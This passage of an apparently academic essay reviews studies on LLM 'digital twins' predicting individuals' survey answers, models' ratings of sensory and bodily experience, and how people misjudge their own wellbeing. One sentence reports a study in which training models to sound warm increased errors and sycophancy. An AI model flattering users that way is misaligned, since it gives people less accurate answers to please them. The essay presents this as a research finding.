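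The two teams' main correlations aren't comparable either. Park and colleagues correlate each person's answers with the twin's across different traits or games. A twin can score well on this by predicting that the person is more agreeable than anxious, as most people are. Peng and colleagues correlate across people on a single outcome, where predicting what is typical doesn't help. Park and colleagues also calculate correlations across people, and their interview twins reach 0.56 on personality traits but only 0.11 on the games. The first figure is far higher than Peng and colleagues' result and the second is lower, although both come from the same interviews and the same model.

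How close the new questions are to what the person has already said seems to matter most. A person's views on abortion, prayer in schools and the police predict their answers to other questions in the same survey well, while their scores on personality and reasoning tests are much less useful for predicting whether they would share a particular article. In 2024, Park and colleagues found that survey-based twins did clearly worse than interview twins, but they had hidden all of a person's answers in the same category as the question to be predicted. In the revision they hid only the questions themselves, and the difference disappeared.

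Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, measured accuracy and correlation much as Peng and colleagues did. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed households for 41 years, and tested them on 183 other questions. They used three open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, a little above Peng and colleagues' figure, but their best correlation across people was 0.590, about three times as high. These twins were also built from survey answers, but the new questions came from the same panel as the old ones.

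The models gained less and less from additional data, and the most informative three quarters of the questions provided most of the benefit. With all the data available, the models were also more accurate when given the person's past answers as a dialogue than when given a narrative summary.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, asked models to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire and varied how relevant the data about each person was. Models given earlier answers relevant to the traits in question did nearly as well as those given all the data the researchers had, and occasionally better. Models given only demographics did much worse.

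For the teacher, a few letters about her mother's last illness might therefore be more useful than years of emails about concerts. The successes show only that models are fairly good at applying what a person has said to closely related questions, and nobody has yet shown that they can apply it much more widely.

### People far from the average

A P4 that predicted the majority's choice for every patient would be wrong about patients who would choose differently. A digital twin can fail in the same way and still have a low average error. Suppose 100 people take a test scored from 1 to 5. Eighty of them score 3, ten score 1 and ten score 5. A program that predicts 3 for everyone is off by only 0.4 points on average, but it is off by 2 points for each of the twenty people who didn't score 3.

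Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked for this problem. They gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. They measured accuracy separately for people with low, middling and high scores, and the models did better near the middle. For people at the extremes, the models' answers often stayed close to average, or were accurate at one end of a trait and inaccurate at the other. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them, and longer extracts did not reliably help.

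Part of the difficulty was inferring the traits from the posts. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores, it could usually produce answers that fit them, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are also old models, and people seldom write Facebook posts to explain what they are like. An interview with Opus 5.5 might do much better at the extremes. But in Park and colleagues' revision, even the twins with the full data varied only 87% as much as the participants did, so some of this pull towards the middle remains.

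Zhang and Ma found the same pull toward the middle in newer models. They tested Qwen 2.5 Max, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b and three versions of DeepSeek on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. On every task, the models tended to overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones.

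The twins' answers were also more reasonable than people's. In one scenario about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse it because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than cause a smaller harm by acting. Across five models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused. Psychologists call this preference a bias, but a twin has to reproduce it to predict correctly what a person who has it would choose.

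Even when the twins' average answers look right, they may not reflect a trait in the same way people's answers do. Zhang and Ma, who also tested Qwen 3.5 Plus on personality questions, checked whether each question was as closely tied to its trait in the twins as in people. None of the models passed. Many questions were more closely tied to the trait in the twins, so a twin's answers about different worries, for example, would tend to agree more than a person's.

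### A test that would decide it

Park and colleagues have shown that a model can predict a person's answers to familiar survey questions better from the person's own words than from five demographic facts. To find out whether a model understands the individual, researchers would need to test it on people who differ from their groups, using questions far from anything those people have told it.

Researchers could look for pairs of people who match on age, sex, race, education, income, religion and politics but consistently give opposite answers on some topic. They would remove everything either person had said about that topic from the interviews, then swap the interviews, as one could swap two patients' letters to test a P4. Park and colleagues already have most of the data for such a study.

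If people's own interviews gave clearly better predictions than the exchanged ones, both for people at the extremes and for those near the middle, the model would have learned something about them that it could not have learned from their group membership.

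## Whether missing experience shows in what models get wrong

Digital twins make many mistakes that have nothing to do with lacking a body, such as portraying people's political views as more consistent than they are. Mistakes would suggest missing experience if they were concentrated on sensation, movement and feelings inside the body, such as nausea or breathlessness, and persisted however much text about these things the models were trained on.

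Models may make these mistakes because people seldom describe many of these feelings, so models have read too little about them. If the mistakes become less common as models get more text or get better at using it, missing data is the likely cause. If they don't, that would give some support to the view that understanding requires having felt something.

### How strongly people smell a flower

Psychologists have collected ratings of words from thousands of people, who answered questions such as how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the 18 questions were not directly about the body, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a thing is. Six were about the senses, including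 interoception (sensing the inside of one's own body), and five were about moving particular parts of the body. About 4,442 words had human ratings on all 18 questions.

The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly people experience each thing. The models then had to predict people's reports, which is also what a patient's family would want a model to do.

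The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. GPT-4 did on all seven non-bodily questions, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. The other models did so on two to four of the non-bodily questions and none of the bodily ones.

This looks like the pattern that missing experience would produce, but the details fit less well. The four senses on which GPT-4 did well were sight, touch, taste and interoception, and it fell short on hearing and smell. If the lack of a body were the problem, hunger and heartbeat should have been among the hardest things to rate. GPT-4 also did well on movements of the hands and arms but not on those of the legs, although it has neither. (The boundary between doing well and falling short is rough, because only 105 pairs of people had rated enough of the same words to provide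 the comparison for each sense.)

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement, but their data can't distinguish between them. People may seldom describe their movements in words, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

They also compared models trained on text alone with models trained on text and images. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the questions most closely connected with vision, including those about touch. How closely a question was connected with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models and 26% between the two Google models. GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement. But if images did help with the questions about touch, they supplied information that the text-only model lacked, presumably without teaching GPT-4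 what velvet feels like.

### The same questions for newer models

These are old models. The GPT-4 ratings date from the middle of 2023, although Xu and colleagues found that the later DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, come closest to a repeat on more recent ones. They had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 questions, and calculated how well each model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and two separate groups of people would reach about 0.87 on average. These are the results for seven of the models:

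| Model | Senses | Self-motion | Emotion and thought | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

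Models have largely overcome their weakness on the senses, and the strongest now match people better there than on emotion and thought. Within a family, size made much of the difference. The smaller version of Llama 3.1 had a correlation of −0.16 with people on the senses, and the larger version had 0.73. Images don't seem to have been necessary, since Qwen 3 8B reached 0.81 and a related model that also handles images reached only 0.30. The two may differ in other ways, though.

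Self-motion is still a weak point, and larger models are not reliably better at it. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, scored 0.69, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12. Neither has a body, so lacking one cannot explain the difference. This column is also based on a single question, whether the rater relates the word to self-motion, and some models may interpret that question differently from people.

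Results on metaphors are also mixed. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found that GPT models rated metaphors about movement and objects much as people did, but did somewhat less well on metaphors about sound and the body. The paper connects this with languages having more words for what we see than for what we hear. The models' ratings differed more from people's on how easy a metaphor is to picture, especially when people found it very easy. The paper advises researchers to prefer items that depend little on the senses and movement.

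### Training a model on other people's sensations

If models lack only information, or practice in using it, training should help. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of how 2,358 English words relate to the senses and movement. They then tested it on 1,572 other words.

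Their main measure compares the distances between words in the model's ratings with those in people's ratings. Each word has a profile of 11 ratings, and the researchers calculated the distance between every two words' profiles. If people's ratings put "shout" close to "sing" and far from "velvet", a good model's ratings should too. The correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.19 before training to 0.72 afterwards.

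Some of this improvement carried over to ratings the model had not been trained on. Training on Dutch ratings raised the figure for English words to 0.58. It also raised the figure for movement from about 0.1 to about 0.35, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. But training on some 800 multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell hardly improved the model's ratings, and on five of the 11 dimensions they were no better than before.

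The results could mean that a model can learn about sensations from what people say about them, or only that it can learn to imitate ratings. It did more than memorise a list, because its ratings also improved on new words and across languages. But before training, its ratings of how strongly people see things had a slightly negative correlation with people's own. A model that can describe a sunset had very likely already learned that people see sunsets, so it was probably using the scale oddly, and much of the training taught it what the raters meant by a 0 or a 5. If so, the model had already picked up much of the knowledge from ordinary text.

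The poor result on the multiple-choice questions fits the suspicion that the models are imitating, because real knowledge about sensations should help with both tasks. But the comparison is uneven, since the model trained on English ratings had almost 26,000 examples. A more informative test would be to train a model on ratings and check whether it gets better at answering practical questions, such as which foods are hardest to swallow with a sore throat.

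The ratings are a kind of testimony. People who had smelled flowers reported the experience as numbers, much as patients tell a surgeon that their pain is a 6 out of 10. Wu and colleagues therefore provide evidence against the claim that only something with sensations can predict what people will report about their own. Whether a model would use such knowledge when nobody asks for it is a separate question.

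### What models leave out unless asked

Chlapanis and colleagues also tested this with 293 abstract nouns. In an earlier study, people had listed whatever properties or situations came to mind for each noun. The researchers had the models do the same, giving four answers per noun, and sorted the answers into sensations and movements, emotions and other inner states, social situations, and word associations.

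People gave inner states in about 33% of their answers, compared with 14% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models gave word associations nearly half the time, and people did so about a quarter of the time. The models gave sensations and movements about as often as people did, but often for different words. The highest correlation between any model and people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

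On 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating words but only 32% when listing properties. They can link a word to emotion when asked, but seldom mention emotion otherwise.

Leaving out something important could matter more to a patient than a wrong rating. If the choir teacher's family asked a model what independence means to her, it might write about freedom and self-reliance but omit her shame when a nurse had to dress her, even though it would readily agree that shame was part of it if her daughter mentioned it. Montemayor and colleagues had a similar worry when they argued that a doctor's feelings direct attention to the details that matter.

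Missing experience is only one possible cause. Developers first train a model to continue text, which produces a "base" model, and then train it further to be a helpful assistant. In two pairs that Chlapanis and colleagues compared, inner states made up 23% to 24% of the base models' answers and 17% to 18% of the assistants'. The base models have felt no more than the assistants have, so the further training probably accounts for part of the shortfall. (The comparison isn't perfect, because base models need extra examples to do the task at all.)

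The wording of the request also mattered somewhat. Three leading models gave answers less like people's when the researchers told them to recall moments they had personally experienced. Telling the models to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised the correlation for Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.27 to 0.34. The human lists came from a German study, so translation may have lowered the scores, but the best model did no better in a second experiment that used English words.

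### Feelings in the stomach and imagined futures

Research on beauty tests bodily feeling more directly. In a Japanese experiment, 511 people looked at photographs, rated how beautiful they were, and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, showed the same 347 photographs to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked similar questions.

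The models did well at rating the beauty of photographs. Their ratings were about 1.3 points out of 9 higher than people's, but still closer to a typical person's ratings than another person's were. They also mostly agreed with people about which emotions go with beauty, such as joy and admiration, though only the models associated it with awe. They did much worse on bodily sensations. People felt stronger sensations in the upper abdomen when a photograph was more beautiful. None of the models clearly reproduced this, and most associated beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet.

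Abe and colleagues think that feelings inside the body may be especially hard to learn from text, because people differ in how well they notice them and in the words they use for them. They also mention less interesting explanations. The models had to give a number for each of seven body parts, while people clicked on a picture. Anthropic has also trained Claude to prefer answers that don't imply it has a body, which might distort its answers about where it feels something.

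*A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025), a review of studies that use such body maps, notes that some of people's maps may reflect metaphors and culture, with no measurable change in the body. If people clicked on the abdomen because of a common figure of speech, a model trained on text should have reproduced the pattern easily, which makes the models' failure more puzzling. People and models also had to answer in different ways, and researchers need to rule out that explanation before attributing the failure to the models' lack of a body.

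Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, looked at experiences that people imagine. They used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who had received either no message or one of 11 short interventions about climate change. Some interventions gave evidence or arguments, some described what other people do, and others asked people to imagine something, for example by writing a letter as their future self. Li and Ji gave three small models each person's details and had them predict that person's answers.

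The models overestimated how much the interventions changed people's minds, especially when the interventions asked people to imagine something. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effect on belief in climate change by 10.1 points for these interventions, 8.1 for arguments and 3.3 for messages about other people's behaviour. Li and Ji suggest that an argument's effect comes mostly from its text, while the effect of asking someone to imagine something depends on the experience it evokes, which varies from person to person and is seldom written down.

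This explanation combines the two causes, since the data would be missing because the experience is hard to put into words. But the difference between imagination and argument is only two points, and less than one point for support for climate policies, so most of the error has little to do with inner experience. If the teacher's surgeon asked her to picture her first Christmas after the operation, a model like these would probably overestimate both how much that changed her mind and how much the survival figures did.

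### People who have never seen colour

People born blind have heard others talk about red all their lives without ever seeing it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses them as a test of whether concepts depend on experience. If they know what sighted people know about colour, language must be able to supply that knowledge.

Missing experience largely does show in what models get wrong. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about what causes things to have their colours. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind people agree with sighted people more about the colours of bananas, and of things such as stop signs whose colour has a purpose, than about the colours of manufactured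 things whose colour has none. A plausible reason is that people mention the colour of a stop sign more often than that of a particular kind of chair.

Missing experience can also leave gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people both judged elephants larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort the foods into groups.

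The blind participants knew that tomatoes are red but did not treat colour as important when sorting. Similarly, the models Chlapanis and colleagues tested could rate how emotional a word is, but did not mention emotion on their own when listing properties. Experience may affect what someone thinks of first more than what they know. This is a guess based on two different kinds of study, and blind people have good practical reasons not to sort vegetables by colour. They also have their other senses and a full range of feelings, so their success doesn't prove that something without any sensations could do as well.

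### Checking a guess against the speaker's own report

Research on empathic accuracy comes closer to testing whether someone can understand a frightened patient than ratings of single words do. Typically, a person talks on video about something that happened to them and afterwards reports what they were feeling at the time. Other people watch the video and guess what the speaker felt, and the researchers score the guesses against the speaker's report.

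Words are a very useful cue in these studies. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* found that people who relied on what the speaker said guessed more accurately. This is encouraging because language models often have only words to go on.

If similar experience helps people understand each other, autistic people should have some advantage in reading other autistic people. *Do you feel me?* tested this. Participants overall were less accurate about autistic speakers than about others, especially for happiness (average scores of 0.78 and 0.87). This gap did not differ significantly between autistic and non-autistic participants, though with about 75 participants, the study could have missed a small advantage. And since both groups have felt happiness and sadness, the results are weak evidence about a judge who has never felt anything.

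*Beyond rating scales* describes a similar result for models. Researchers asked 608 people open questions about their wellbeing and used a language model to turn the answers into scores. These scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the same people's answers on a standard rating scale, close to the limit set by the scale's reliability. But general wellbeing is probably easier to assess than a moment of pain, and people answering such questions are usually trying to make their state clear, unlike the teacher who writes to a friend that she supposes she'll manage.

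Tests of emotional intelligence are a weaker substitute. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. Such tests usually ask what someone in a short scenario would feel or should do, and the correct answer comes from experts or from what most people say. A model can therefore do very well by knowing what people usually feel, but that knowledge fails with an unusual patient.

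Even more studies measure how caring a reply sounds. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviewed eight studies that measured empathy, and most found models' replies at least as empathetic as doctors'. In one, clinicians rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and 5% of the doctors'. These ratings don't show whether a model understands patients, because raters judge the reply's tone and nobody asks the patient whether it was right about what they felt. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports that training models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.9 points when the user had mentioned an emotion.

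### Telling missing experience from missing data

Most of these studies compare bodily topics with other topics without controlling for how much people have written about each. A better experiment would vary both whether a topic is bodily and how much people have written about it. Among bodily topics, it could compare toothache, which people describe often, with the feeling of air passing through a speech valve, which few people have described. Among other topics, it could compare divorce, which people have written a great deal about, with how one particular choir chooses its soloists, which they have written very little about.

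The researchers would collect new reports on each topic, written after the models' training ended, and have the models predict what each person said. If models err because they lack data, they should do badly on the valve and the choir and well on toothache and divorce. If they err because they lack experience, they should do badly on both bodily topics, the valve and toothache.

The researchers would then give the models other patients' accounts of the valve, first ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. Former patients and healthy doctors would read the same accounts and make the same predictions. For the questions about pain, the researchers would also include people who have never felt pain. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* uses similar reasoning. Colour-blind people have never seen certain colours as others do, but they share a language and culture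 with people who have. If they connect the same emotions with those colours, shared knowledge must be enough to make the connection.

The researchers should ask every participant and model what would bother the patient most before asking for any ratings. Otherwise they could miss the kind of failure that appeared when models had to come up with properties on their own.

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes between experience that is necessary for knowledge, useful but not necessary, or irrelevant to it. If people who feel no pain and models both stopped improving well short of the former patients, however many accounts they read, having felt pain would seem necessary. If both caught up after a thousand accounts, it would be useful but not necessary. If only the models stayed behind, never having felt pain could not be the whole reason.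 The cause might be that they have no feelings at all, or that their training taught them to avoid talking as if they had a body. Researchers could test the second explanation by running the experiment on base models too.

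## Whether people's statements reveal how well their lives go

Most of the studies described so far score a model against what people report about themselves. This is reasonable for measuring how strong a flower smells to people, but less so for wellbeing, because people can misjudge how well their lives are going and are often wrong about how well they would go in another condition. A model that learned to reproduce these mistakes would get a high score.

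These mistakes mislead a daughter or a doctor as easily as a machine.

### What healthy people expect of dialysis

The choir teacher's remark that she could not live without her voice is a forecast of her own feelings. To find out how good such forecasts are, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, compared them with feelings recorded as they happened. They recruited 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filtered their blood. Each patient had a healthy counterpart of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random several times a day and asked how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Everyone also estimated their mood from memory and in imagined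 circumstances. These are the averages:

| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood that week, from memory | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mood if on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood if they had never had kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The healthy people thought they would feel bad on average if they were on dialysis. The patients felt good on average, nearly as good as the healthy people did. The difference of 0.13 could be due to chance, although with so few people the researchers could easily have missed a small real difference.

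Even after years of dialysis, the patients also did not realize how little it had changed their mood. They thought their mood would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, but the healthy people averaged only 0.83.

Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part. The volunteers were probably not unusually cheerful, though, because patients who declined but filled in a short questionnaire rated their usual mood at 0.74.

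If losing a larynx is like dialysis in this respect, the teacher will feel better after surgery than she expects. But the two may differ, because a dialysis patient loses time and can still talk and work, while the operation would take away the activity the teacher built her life around. Riis and colleagues accept that people cannot get used to some conditions, and think only that people overestimate how many such conditions there are.

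### Getting used to an illness, and misremembering it

Hedonic adaptation is the return of people's mood towards its old level after a change in their lives. Healthy people tend to underestimate it, but people whose lives have just changed can overestimate it. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) followed people with new disabilities, including 54 who had recently lost a limb. The participants expected their wellbeing to improve considerably, but it hardly did.

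These results are compatible, because the dialysis patients had been on the machine for 3.3 years on average, while the amputees were just beginning to live with their amputations. But the results mean that a model can't correct all patients' expectations in the same way. If it had learned that patients adapt better than they expect, it might rightly encourage the teacher before her operation but give her false hope a month after it.

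People also forget what an illness was like. After a colostomy, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. *Misremembering colostomies* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 195 people who had had this operation, 100 of whom had since had it reversed, and 567 members of the public. Participants were asked how many years of life they would give up to avoid a colostomy. Someone who thinks eight years without one are as good as ten years with one values life with a colostomy at 0.8.

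Former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as much as people who had never had one. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients were applying a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them rather than remembering how they had felt. Alternatively, the people who minded their colostomy most may have been the most eager to have it reversed.

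Mill's test for comparing two pleasures relied on judges who had experienced both. The former patients had lived with and without a colostomy, and they disagreed with people who still had one. This also weakens the idea that people understand a feeling in others because they have felt it themselves, because a memory of nausea or shame can change until it resembles what everyone else imagines.

A model learns about illness from patients' diaries, memoirs written years later, and accounts by people who have only imagined being ill. The diaries are the best evidence of how the illness felt from day to day, but they may be a small part of the model's training data. If the teacher's family asks a model what life with a speech valve is like, they should also ask which of these sources its answer draws on.

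### Good lives that other people expect to be bad

In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) examined why many people with serious, lasting disabilities report a good quality of life when most outsiders think their daily existence must be undesirable. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent. People who thought their lives were good and people who thought they were poor gave similar accounts of what mattered, which was a balance between body, mind and spirit, and harmonious relationships with others.

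Nearly half of these people did not call their quality of life good, and the percentage includes no comparison with people without disabilities. But more than half did, so an observer cannot infer a bad life from a serious disability. A year after the teacher's operation, her daughter may see the hole in her mother's neck and the empty seat in the choir, while the teacher thinks of her husband, her grandchildren and a pupil who visits on Thursdays.

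Some people doubt such reports. The Reeve Foundation's *The Disability Paradox Explained* discusses a film whose presenter, who has brittle bone disease and struggles with depression, is uneasy about how happy other disabled people say they are. It also mentions the suspicion that they are in denial, or cheerful in public and miserable in private. The dialysis study is evidence against that suspicion, at least for dialysis patients. Each patient answered about 39 times during ordinary days, when they had little reason to pretend to be happy, and their estimates of their own mood were accurate.

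A model can misjudge what people say about their lives by being too sceptical or too trusting. If it discounts the teacher's report because most people think they would hate to lose their voice, it gives other people's predictions more weight than her own experience. A model that accepts every cheerful message to her daughter may miss that she writes differently to her sister.

### When a seven no longer means the same thing

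Suppose the teacher rates her life at 7 out of 10 before the operation and at 7 again a year later. Her life may be as good as it was, or her standards may have dropped, so that she now calls a 7 what she used to call a 5. Psychologists call such a change in standards scale recalibration, or renorming.

Riis and colleagues could not rule out that a "very pleasant" moment meant something more modest to a dialysis patient than to a healthy person, but they thought it unlikely. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that people with and without a condition disagreed about it even more when the points on the scale were clearly defined. If shifting standards had caused the disagreement, clear definitions should have reduced it. In another study, the disagreement persisted on scales whose points people cannot reinterpret.

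That evidence is about groups, so the teacher's family cannot use it to tell whether she now means something different by a 7. A model given only her two ratings could not tell either. Asking her to rate last year again by today's standards would not settle it, because she may misremember last year, as the colostomy patients apparently did. It would be better to ask about things that need no rating, such as how often she woke in the night last week or when she last put off seeing a friend. A model with dated letters could look for the same kinds of facts in them.

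### Wanting less because less is on offer

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. They differ from hedonic adaptation, which is a change in how people feel rather than what they want. Either can happen without the other. For example, someone can feel fine again while still wanting her old life back.

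If the teacher's hospital had no speech therapist and nobody had told her about the valve, she might sincerely write after the operation that she didn't mind using a notepad. A model that took this as her settled preference would predict that she wouldn't want a valve, and an insurer might welcome that prediction because it could save the cost of one.

The best way to find out is to offer her the valve. If she accepts it at once, what she wrote about the notepad reflected her options more than her wishes. If she tries the valve and goes back to the notepad, she meant what she wrote. When nobody can offer her the valve, the next best evidence is what she knew and what options she had when she wrote the sentence. A summary of her preferences would probably leave that out.

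But the idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes another person's preference can dismiss it as adaptive. The Reeve Foundation's article compares one doubt about disabled people's happiness to the idea of the "happy slave", who is content because he knows nothing better. Showing that the teacher's preference is adaptive would require evidence that she herself would choose differently if she had more options, not just that her daughter would.

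The sentence about the notepad can therefore be an accurate report of her mood but a poor guide to what she would want if she had more options. How much this matters depends on the theory of wellbeing.

### Predicting life satisfaction from a survey profile

A model that is going to correct people's reports of their wellbeing should at least be able to predict those reports. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries, all of whom had answered the World Values Survey. The models received a short profile of each person, based on their survey answers about such things as income, health, religion and trust in institutions, and guessed how satisfied that person was with their life. The paper compares these guesses with the people's own answers and with predictions from ordinary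 regression, a statistical method that finds the weights for income, health and so on that best fit a sample.

Regression was off by 1.37 points on average. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini were off by 1.57 points, and Gemma 3 27B, the least accurate, by 1.80. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell between them. Regression had an advantage, because it had learned from the satisfaction scores of 80% of the sample, and the models had seen none. (The models also answered on a scale from 0 to 10, while the survey's scale starts at 1, which may have added a little to their errors.)

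Every method did worst with people at the ends of the scale, particularly those who rated their satisfaction at 4 or lower, who are the most important people to notice in health care. The language models had this problem more than regression did.

The models also gave too much weight to poor health, unemployment and education in the profiles, and too little to income and to how free people felt to run their own lives. Overrating poor health resembles the mistake healthy people made about dialysis. The models may have learned this bias from what healthy people write about illness, though the study did not test that. A model with the same bias would probably underestimate how satisfied the teacher would be after surgery, and might not account for whether she still felt in charge of her life.

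Differences between countries mostly disappeared in the models' guesses. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are more satisfied than would be expected from their circumstances, but the models treated them as average or slightly less satisfied. The models tended to make larger errors for poorer countries with less internet access, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

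Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted to know whether models reason about what makes people satisfied or just follow similarities between words. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, describes the experiment in full. Since real causes of happiness might already appear in the training data, the researchers invented some. They had an OpenAI model write fake research papers reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The models received these papers in their prompts and rated ordinary survey profiles with one extra fact added.

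In some profiles, the extra fact was the unicorn voices or the dinosaur. In others, it was one of five activities that the papers never mentioned. These form a gradual series from the unicorn voices to the dinosaur, and include hearing messages from mythical beings, befriending creatures that speak riddles and keeping a dragon as a pet. A model that relied only on the reported findings should have ignored all five.

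The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama fell steadily as the activity became less like the unicorn voices and more like the dinosaur. When the fake papers reported the opposite findings, these predictions rose instead. Papers about unrelated inventions had no such effect. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models', but too little to distinguish from chance.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface associations between words and lack conceptual understanding. The experiment doesn't fully support this. If someone had shown that unicorn voices make people happier, it would be sensible to guess that messages from other mythical beings might too. Doctors reason similarly when they apply a finding about one drug to a closely related one. The researchers did not give people the same task, and people might well have answered as the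 models did.

The experiment shows how a model could go wrong about an unusual patient. A model with a lot of data about people who had lost their hearing, and little about people who had lost their larynx, might apply findings about the first group to the second because both have lost something connected with sound. That would help only if the conditions are alike in ways that matter, such as whether the person can follow a conversation, and similar descriptions don't guarantee that they are.

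### Newer models and people's own accounts

The models in that study were small or cheap even by 2025 standards, and they received survey variables, such as a score of 7 out of 10 for perceived freedom, instead of anything people had written about their lives. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a strong model would do when reading the teacher's letters.

In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure*, Powdthavee (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people, still using survey profiles, and examined how much the guesses varied. Among people with similar incomes, life satisfaction had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 2.17 points. The standard deviation was 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's guesses, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5's and 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna's. So the models understated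 the variation by 24% to 60%.

Some of this understatement of variation is unavoidable. If people with a certain profile give answers anywhere from 4 to 8, the best single guess for each of them is about 6, so the guesses vary less than the answers. Regression also understated the variation for this reason. The models did reproduce much of the pattern in how people's answers vary. Their guesses varied more for poor people than for richer ones, as people's own answers do, and Claude's still did when Powdthavee deleted income from the profiles. But the models often misjudged how many people were very dissatisfied.

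Given the spread of about 2.17 points in Powdthavee's figures and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a program that guessed the average for everyone would be off by about 1.7 points. The four models of 2025 did little or no better. Even regression, which was off by 1.37 points, removed only about a fifth of that error, so most of what made one person more satisfied than another was not in the profiles.

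People's accounts of their own lives might contain more information about their wellbeing. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz, 2026) used recordings of 111 people in Scotland describing a typical day during the Covid-19 lockdown. Each person had also filled in a questionnaire on six aspects of wellbeing, such as purpose in life and relations with others. Twelve open models estimated the questionnaire scores from the transcripts, which averaged about 150 words.

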